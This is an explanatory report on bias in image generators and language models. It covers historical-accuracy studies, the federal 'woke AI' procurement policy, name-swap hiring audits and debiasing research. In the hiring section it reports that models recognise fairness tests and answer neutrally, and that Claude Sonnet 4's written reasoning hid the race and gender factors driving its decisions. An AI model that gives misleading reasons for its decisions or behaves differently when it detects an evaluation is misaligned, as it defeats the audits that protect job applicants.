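Wan and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors while keeping the diversity instruction. In their most successful method, a program searches Wikipedia for passages about who took part in the event, and a language model summarises the participants' race or gender from those passages. The program adds the summary to the prompt before DALL·E 3 draws the picture. A second version skips the search and has the language model describe the participants using only what it learned in training.

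They compared both with a language model told to think step by step before writing the final prompt. The table gives the results for race.

| What the researchers added | Accuracy, "diverse" phrase | Surplus | Accuracy, "irrespective" phrase | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity phrase only | 56.6% | 28.4% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 23.5% |
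| Phrase and facts from the language model | 66.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| Phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% | 69.5% | 14.4% |

When given facts from Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than it had been without any diversity phrase. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but little on gender. In some cases, the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part in an event, but then planned how to change this because it had been instructed to add diversity.

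The test favours the Wikipedia method because the researchers found the passages with the same search procedure they used to build the answer key. The method would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly. It also needs a generator that can follow long prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed to produce meaningful pictures from such prompts in early trials.

Every entry in DoFaiR is historical, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a prompt for "a doctor". Retrieved facts about American physicians might lead it to draw 39% women. A developer who wanted equal shares of men and women would still have to specify that, because a system can look up who was in the Senate in 1850 but not which proportions to use for an unnamed doctor.

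### Historical errors without an added instruction

Image generators also misrepresent the past when nobody has asked for diversity. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. Their prompts had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and covered every combination of 100 activities and ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. Each model made ten pictures per prompt.

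Some of the errors involved objects rather than people, such as headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th and a laptop in the 1930s. To count these anachronisms, the researchers had a language model suggest objects that might wrongly appear, then had three models that can read images check each picture and vote. The vote flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. These rates are approximate, since the vote agreed with human judges on only 75% of a sample.

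The headphones came from prompts about listening to music. According to De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, the models relied more on the activity than on the date. Most online pictures of people listening to music are recent, so a typical picture differs from a historically correct one. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its 17th-century pictures look like engravings, and the other two models made most of theirs look like paintings. These styles can hide the mistake by making a scene look as if it comes from the period, even when it has the wrong objects or people in it.

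The demographic results are less certain because good historical statistics don't exist for most of the prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had GPT-4o estimate the plausible shares of each gender and race for every activity and period. Compared with those estimates, FLUX drew too many men cooking and dining but too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education. All three models generally drew too many White people, though less so for the 21st century. For some activities, such as farming and religion, the images showed more non-White people than estimated.

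The researchers warn that these estimates are no substitute for historical records or expert judgement, and that they inherit GPT-4o's biases. The researchers could check the estimates only against published statistics on education, agriculture and work, which go back no further than the 19th century. GPT-4o's average error against these statistics was 4.6 points. The statistics recorded continents instead of race, so nobody has checked the racial estimates directly.

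The prompts also don't specify a place. Most of the world's farmers in the 17th century lived in Asia, while nearly all of those in Europe were White. Whether GPT-4o's picture of "a person farming in the 17th century" shows the wrong race therefore depends on where the scene is set. The study is strongest where the images contradict well-known history, as with the women in 17th-century education. That error came from an open model with no known diversity instruction, so a historically false image doesn't prove that a company added such an instruction.

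### Newer generators

The evidence on more recent generators comes mostly from requests for present-day people. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tested five models, including Google's Imagen 4, by comparing neutral prompts with prompts that encouraged diversity for five occupations, such as nurse and chief executive. With the diversity prompts, some models produced a better mix, others overcorrected until nearly everyone belonged to the same group, and some hardly changed, so an instruction that works on one generator can fail on another.

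*KG-FairDiff* (2026) rewrites prompts using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The rewriting increased variety in a generator that lacked it and slightly reduced variety in two that already had more. One of the paper's measures is the effective number of groups, meaning the number of equally common groups that would be as varied as the actual mix of people. For race, the maximum is seven. The rewriting raised this number from 1.56 to 2.82 on a Qwen model and lowered it from 3.97 to 3.52 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. For race and gender combined, where the maximum is 14, it lowered the number from 6.32 to 5.05 on Gemini 3 Pro.

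Without added instructions, some of Google's newer image generators overrepresent White people, the opposite of the Gemini app's error in 2024. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew almost only White people with each of the four prompt wordings tested. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people by 20% in pictures of workers. These results don't show what Google changed after the pause, because neither study tested the model that failed.

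Such a default can make a generator seem more historically accurate than it is. A generator that draws nearly everyone as White will get the race of senators in 1850 right even if it has no information about the Senate. A fair test has to include events from other parts of the world, as DoFaiR does.

### The "woke AI" order

The altered historical figures became part of the case for a federal policy. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, another that refused to celebrate the achievements of White people while accepting the same request for other groups, and a text answer about misgendering. It names no products, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No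 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the order to 2024 cases involving Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

The order blames the altered figures on a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). Google agreed that an attempt at diversity went too far, but not that anyone chose to sacrifice accuracy. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted inaccurate historical pictures and had failed to allow for them.

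Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public.

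Two of the order's three examples involve pictures, but it covers only models that generate natural-language responses. White House budget director Russell Vought issued the implementing guidance that December, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must apply it to all purchases of language models except those for national security systems, but to image generators only "where practicable". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

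Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for details of the system-level prompts that guide a model's answers, or of changes that other companies made later. Disclosing such details could have settled the argument about hidden words in Gemini.

The principles are easier to apply to a senator from 1850, where historical accuracy gives a clear answer, than to a doctor. For a doctor, there is no neutral setting, because even an unadjusted generator has a skew. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could describe OpenAI's firefighter technique as well as Gemini's Founding Fathers. A rule against all such adjustments would make the opposite mistake by treating every request like a historical one. The exception for judgements that users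 can see leaves some room for adjustment, because a company might comply by disclosing that it varies the people in its outputs. Vought's version of the neutrality principle also drops the order's explicit mention of DEI.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, softened the rules in late September 2026 when it issued a contract clause for language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy. The clause replaces the order's phrase "historical accuracy" with "accuracy". The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content",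 and can suspend them at any time.

The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking process will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order itself has not changed. On October 20, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates for carrying out the order and told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

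Critics disagree about what is wrong with the policy. On the day of the signing, the civil rights advocate A. Prince Albert told theGrio that the order would "hardwire outright biased technologies" into government services (*Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim*, 2025). He worries that it discourages the corrections biased systems need. Others object that the rules are too vague to follow. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. She feared officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose outputs they disliked.

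Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the goal of unbiased systems but doubts that the budget office's guidance will achieve it. Under the guidance, vendors can supply their own test results, user complaints go to the vendor, and agencies have to revise existing contracts only as far as practicable. Her claim that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual is too strong for systems that can look things up, since retrieved facts made DALL·E 3's historical pictures more accurate. Her point about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because in March 2026 federal agencies were still using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, although civil society groups had sent the budget office examples of it repeating Holocaust denial talking points.

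## How hiring tests show language-model bias changing direction

A language model that screens job applications may return only "yes" or "no", so an applicant can't tell whether race or gender affected the answer. Researchers look for such effects with a paired audit, which compares two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. In one large audit, the only model from 2023 favoured applicants with White-sounding names, as American employers do on average. The thirteen newer models either favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or showed no significant gap.

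### From employers to models

Economists first used the method on people. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. The employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Companies differed widely, and the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

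Hiring tests can be stricter with language models than with employers. An employer might notice two identical résumés, but a model that starts each request afresh has no record of the earlier one, so a tester can submit the same profile twice and change only the name.

### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models for hiring bias using 6,006 real postings for entry-level American jobs. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each posting, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero to remove random variation.

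Most pairs received the same answer twice, and those pairs contribute nothing to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the White-coded name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-coded name did. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

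(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck can't explain this one.

The table shows the race results for all fourteen models, along with the gender gaps from a parallel test of 48,048 pairs. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-coded or female names.

| Model | Answered "yes" | "Yes" to White-coded name only | "Yes" to Black-coded name only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
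|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no data |
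| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

All thirteen newer models lean towards Black-coded names, but the gaps for GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3, GPT-oss and Claude 3 Haiku are small enough to be due to chance. The gaps for Gemini and Grok stop being significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. The other seven models clearly favour Black-coded names. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender data significantly favour women.

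Names can still affect a model's answers when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7%), more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences favoured each group about equally often. Some of them may come from leftover randomness in how companies run their models, but an individual applicant could still lose an interview over a name.

Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap with a 1.6-point gap within employers, taken from Kline and colleagues. The main estimate in the employer study is 2.1 points, so the model's gap was about the same size as the human one, not larger. The two gaps match partly because both are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, a Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by about 9%, but lowered the chance of a "yes" from GPT-3.5-turbo by only about 2%, because the model said yes to nearly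 everyone. For rejections, the model's relative gap was larger than the employers'. The model rejected roughly 10% of Black-coded profiles and 8% of White-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter, compared with about 3% among employers.

### A baseline of one model

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal. They propose that early models reproduced a preference for White names from their training text, that later post-training pushed models towards minority names, and that more mature methods then brought them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, going from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

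The audit can't establish the cause, because it didn't vary how the models were trained. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so comparing it with later models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Companies changed their data, model sizes and methods at the same time. Meta released both Llama models in 2024, and their gaps differ by 2.85 points, slightly more than the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Two models released by one company in the same year can therefore differ as much as models from different generations appear to.

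The comparison also uses only one model for 2023, and other tests of that model gave different results. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. It scored Black men 0.30 points below White men, but Black women 0.16 points above White women, so the average race gap was close to zero. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two earlier résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

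### Base models and their tuned versions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 21 racial biases in language models' decisions, all favouring minority groups. It notes that comparing a base model with its own post-trained version would be a cleaner test of the overcorrection explanation. Two studies have since made that comparison, each with ten pairs of models.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, asked models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. The résumés stated race, gender and disability outright. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, from about 2% to about 10% in odds. The advantage of women grew by a similar factor, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%.

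These results support the view that post-training strengthens a preference for Black candidates, but they don't show a reversal, because the base models already slightly favored Black candidates. Qualifications also barely affected the base models' choices, and any factor will have only a small effect on a model that chooses almost at random. Post-training made the weights on education, experience and skills 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, and the weight on race 5.1 times as large. Most of the growth in the racial preference could therefore come from the tuned models choosing less randomly, with a smaller part specific to race.

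*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used names instead of stated race and tested a mostly different set of models. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black applicants by about 1.5 points on average, but nearly all of the increase came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. In the base versions of those two models, Black applicants were at a disadvantage of 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training brought the gaps to −0.2 and +1.0. This change resembles the early part of the sequence that Gao and colleagues propose.

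Only age bias changed consistently after post-training. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, and the average drop across all ten was 3.6 points. Kline and colleagues found that human employers penalised applicants over 40 by only 0.6 points.

The tuned models also agreed with each other much more than the base models did, mainly because they were better at recognising qualifications. An applicant whom one tuned model turns down is therefore more likely to fail with the others. Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants who had less than an even chance against a competing candidate in at least nine of the ten models. This share rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the tuned ones. Among the tuned models, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Human employers differ more, so a person whom one company rejects unfairly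 has a better chance at the next.

Post-training can change how a model treats different groups, for instance if raters reward answers that favour a disadvantaged group. But no one has proven that it reversed the racial preference of a whole generation of models.

### Ratings, choices and list order

Other audits of recent models have found bias in the same direction as Gao and colleagues did, though the auditors asked for different kinds of answer. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed names and pronouns in application materials and found moderate race and gender disparities. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the work, *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, reports that eleven models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men, usually by a few percentage points.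 The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or described the hiring district as mostly White instead of diverse. According to the summary, the pattern may be a sign of overcorrection, but these researchers did not manipulate training either.

For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people. Being chosen was good in half of the 24 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped, so neither gender had better documents overall.

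Models chose women in 56.4% of the favourable cases. The figure fell to 54.1% when the line stating gender was removed and only names indicated it. In the unfavourable cases the choices were nearly even, with men chosen 51.3% of the time. Race mattered much less. Models chose White candidates very slightly less often when the documents stated ethnicity, and the difference disappeared when only names signalled it.

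The order of the two candidates had a larger effect than their gender. Models picked the first-listed person in 57.2% of the favourable cases. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically would give those early in the alphabet an unfair advantage. Bone and colleagues removed this effect by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. These results are some evidence that racial gaps have shrunk in the newest models, but averaging can hide a gap in one of them. Qwen3.5 397B favoured Black-coded names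 by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, and a gap of that size in one of five models would change the average by only 0.2 points.

They also found that models can identify obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when these differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were masking a racial preference, but they do make this kind of test useless for finding one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality, and the models then failed to identify the purpose in nearly all cases. Gao and colleagues avoided the most obvious clue by showing one profile at a time.

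### How realistic details bring bias back

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether telling a model not to discriminate prevents bias, using four such instructions on real résumés. With short, simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps close to zero.

They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With information about Meta added, the racial gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

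Meta's description praises diversity, which might have encouraged the preference. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity and reran the commercial models, the gaps stayed about as large. Asking those models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% brought it back. The one-word answers that Gao and colleagues collected are therefore a poor guide to how the same models would answer with reasoning and a fuller prompt.

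Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning did not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed the model's decision. Race and gender never appeared in the reasoning, which contained ordinary justifications for both outcomes.

Removing names would not have solved the problem either. In another test, anonymous résumés listed membership in a college alumni group. Models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal prestige as well as race, so this result alone doesn't show that the models inferred race.

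### Editing a model's internal signal

Karvonen and Marks then changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving an activation along the direction corresponds to more or less of the concept.

To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on artificial decision scenarios about Black and White people. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the difference by how much each number normally varies, then shortened it to length one. This gives a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. During hiring decisions, a program replaces every activation v with

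v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the White average is at 4 and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint b is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 1.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end at 3, so later layers can no longer tell them apart along that direction. The rest of the activation stays as it was. The program makes the same edit for gender.

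In four open models, the edit reduced gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other material, which supports the idea that the models were inferring race from the college. The average acceptance rate in tests without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in Gemma 3 12B.

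An employer who rents a commercial model can't make this edit without access to its activations. The tests also covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so they don't show whether a similar edit would remove the penalties for age or disability.

### Why some studies find minority applicants worse off

Not every study finds a preference for minorities. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) altered real résumés to suggest different races and had five models score and rank them. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Black versions 0.35 points lower than the originals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them 0.09 lower. Both models also scored the White versions lower, by 0.30 and 0.07. The gaps between Black and White versions were therefore only 0.05 and 0.02, and most of the drop came from altering the résumé, whichever race it suggested.

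The rankings are stronger evidence of a disadvantage. All five models gave Native American résumés the worst average rank, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked White résumés well ahead of every other group. However, the résumés in each ranking came from different originals, so differences in quality may have contributed. Some alterations changed the applicant's activities as well as the name. At least one published figure is inconsistent, with GPT-4o-mini's average rank for Black résumés given as 1.3 in the text and 1.7 in a table.

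*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Match Score, a hiring product made by Eightfold.ai, where all four authors work. They used about 10,000 real applications and counted how often each model scored a group's applicants at or above that model's median.

| Applicants | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
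|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

The impact ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.77 (59.3/76.6), while Match Score's was 0.96.

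Unlike a paired audit, this test used real applicants with different qualifications, and software had removed the names from their résumés. Suppose a model ignores race and approves 60% of applicants with a certain degree and 20% of those without it. If 70% of one group and 40% of another have the degree, the model approves 48% of the first group and 36% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though changing a name would never change a decision. A model can therefore favour Black-coded names in a paired audit and still select a smaller share of Black applicants.

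The low ratios still matter because a requirement that excludes one group more than another may be unnecessary for the job. But they can't show that the language models reacted to race. Match Score was also better at predicting which candidates employers had advanced or hired. If recruiters saw its ratings when making those decisions, the comparison would favour it.

### The Workday case and New York's audit law

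In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. He claims its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He blames the software for blocking him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026).

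The dispute is now about who can sue together. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the three tools in question. The June ruling requires Workday to defend itself, but it did not decide whether the tools discriminated or set a testing requirement for employers. Audits of general-purpose chat models can't show whether Workday's tools discriminated either, because those tools are separate products with their own training data.

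New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Wang and colleagues still listed the law among current regulations in May 2026.

The auditor has to report impact ratios by sex and race, but the law doesn't set a passing score. Even if it did, and used the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the models that Gao and colleagues tested would pass. GPT-3.5-turbo had an impact ratio of about 0.98, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, had a ratio of about 0.93. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, where Bone and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that post-training made models harsher.

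## How debiasing can hide bias or erase real differences

Most hiring audits tested only finished models, so they could not show when a preference appeared or reversed. Researchers who debias a model themselves can measure it before, during and after the change. In their experiments, some corrections turned a stereotype into its opposite, and others made models deny differences that exist in law or fact. Ordinary post-training can also remove a bias from a model's direct answers while strengthening it in indirect ones. It also seems to make models that simulate survey respondents give kinder answers than real people do.

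### Training past neutral

StereoSet is a test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which it favours the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiasUnlearn, a method that tries to bring the score to 50 and keep it there.

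One part of the training lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences. Its penalty for each sentence simplifies to

penalty = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the sentence's current probability divided by its probability before training, and β is a fixed setting. The penalty shrinks whenever r shrinks. The formula does not include the opposite sentence, so it keeps favouring further reductions after the two sentences have become equally likely. A second part of the training raises the probability of sentences that contradict the stereotype. Both parts push in the same direction, and neither has a stopping point at 50. A third part keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones.

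BiasUnlearn has two safeguards against overcorrection. Liu and colleagues mix a few anti-stereotyped sentences into the set the model should forget, so training also suppresses some anti-stereotypes. They also check the score for each type of bias during training. If the gender score falls below 50, for example, the program swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sets, and training starts to suppress the anti-stereotyped sentences instead.

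The table compares the results with those of BiasEdit, an earlier method that edits a model's weights.

| Model | Score before | After BiasUnlearn | After BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 49.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 51.7 | 45.2 |

BiasEdit overcorrected the two larger models. For stereotypes about professions, Llama's score fell to 40.3, meaning it favoured the anti-stereotyped sentence in about 60% of pairs. BiasEdit also lowered Llama's language score by 26 points, compared with less than half a point for BiasUnlearn. The language score measures how often a model favours a meaningful sentence over an irrelevant one.

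Removing either safeguard lowered the method's score. After 1,000 training steps on GPT-2 Large, the full method scored 53.7, compared with 44.7 without the anti-stereotyped sentences in the forgetting set and 43.1 without the part that protects unrelated text. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama on the same sentences with direct preference optimisation, its score kept falling as training continued, so the result depended on when they stopped.

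BiasUnlearn also moved scores on CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of sentence pairs, closer to 50, which means no overall preference. Scores began between 55 and 74 and ended between 47 and 53. But a model can score 50 and still have strong preferences that cancel out between pairs, just as an average gap of zero can hide large gaps that cancel out across occupations.

Fine-tuning can reverse a model's stereotypes even without anti-stereotyped examples. In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on news articles. Articles with the gendered words swapped brought the stereotype score to about 50, which is neutral, and it stayed there. Articles with no gendered words also brought the score to 50, but then tended to push the models towards the opposite stereotypes. The researchers attribute this second drop to forgetting,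 and the models trained on these articles also lost more of their general language ability. A model can therefore pass through a neutral score while it is deteriorating.

Ordinary post-training had barely changed these associations. The chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B scored 65.2 and 66.0 before debiasing, almost the same as their base models.

### "Black", "white" and the missing concept of race

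A post-trained model may reject a stereotype when someone asks about it directly but still reproduce it in a word-matching task. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, wrote 9,232 prompts to compare the two. Direct prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver" and "white" to a word such as "wallet". Indirect prompts asked the model to match the words itself. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or for good and bad qualities.

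An unbiased model should agree with none of the direct statements. In the matching task, it should pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B gave answers biased against "black".

| Version | Direct questions | Matching task |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | 0% | 50% |
| Base model | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Post-trained model | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training almost eliminated the bias that a direct test can detect but made indirect bias much worse. To find out why, Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt. When it said that "black" and "white" were colours, the post-trained model's rate of indirect bias was 93.6%, about the same as with the original wording. When it used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%. The model seemed to treat the ambiguous words as colours, and to avoid the stereotype only when the prompt was clearly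 about race.

They tested this explanation inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour, then replaced the masked word's activations with those for "black" or "white" from the matching task. If the model had represented the words as colours, the replacement should make "color" a more likely answer. The change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race" was 0.188 for the post-trained model and −0.022 for the base model, which represented both meanings about equally. With names, the difference for the post-trained model was −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

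Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model to handle race carefully, but also makes it less likely to detect that race might be involved. Their remedy is to strengthen the concept of race, whereas most debiasing methods try to weaken it. In one experiment, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them during the matching task, and the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people, and the share fell to 42.4%.

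Fine-tuning only the early layers worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them and had fewer side effects. It also reduced biased answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning and 16.8% after fine-tuning every layer.

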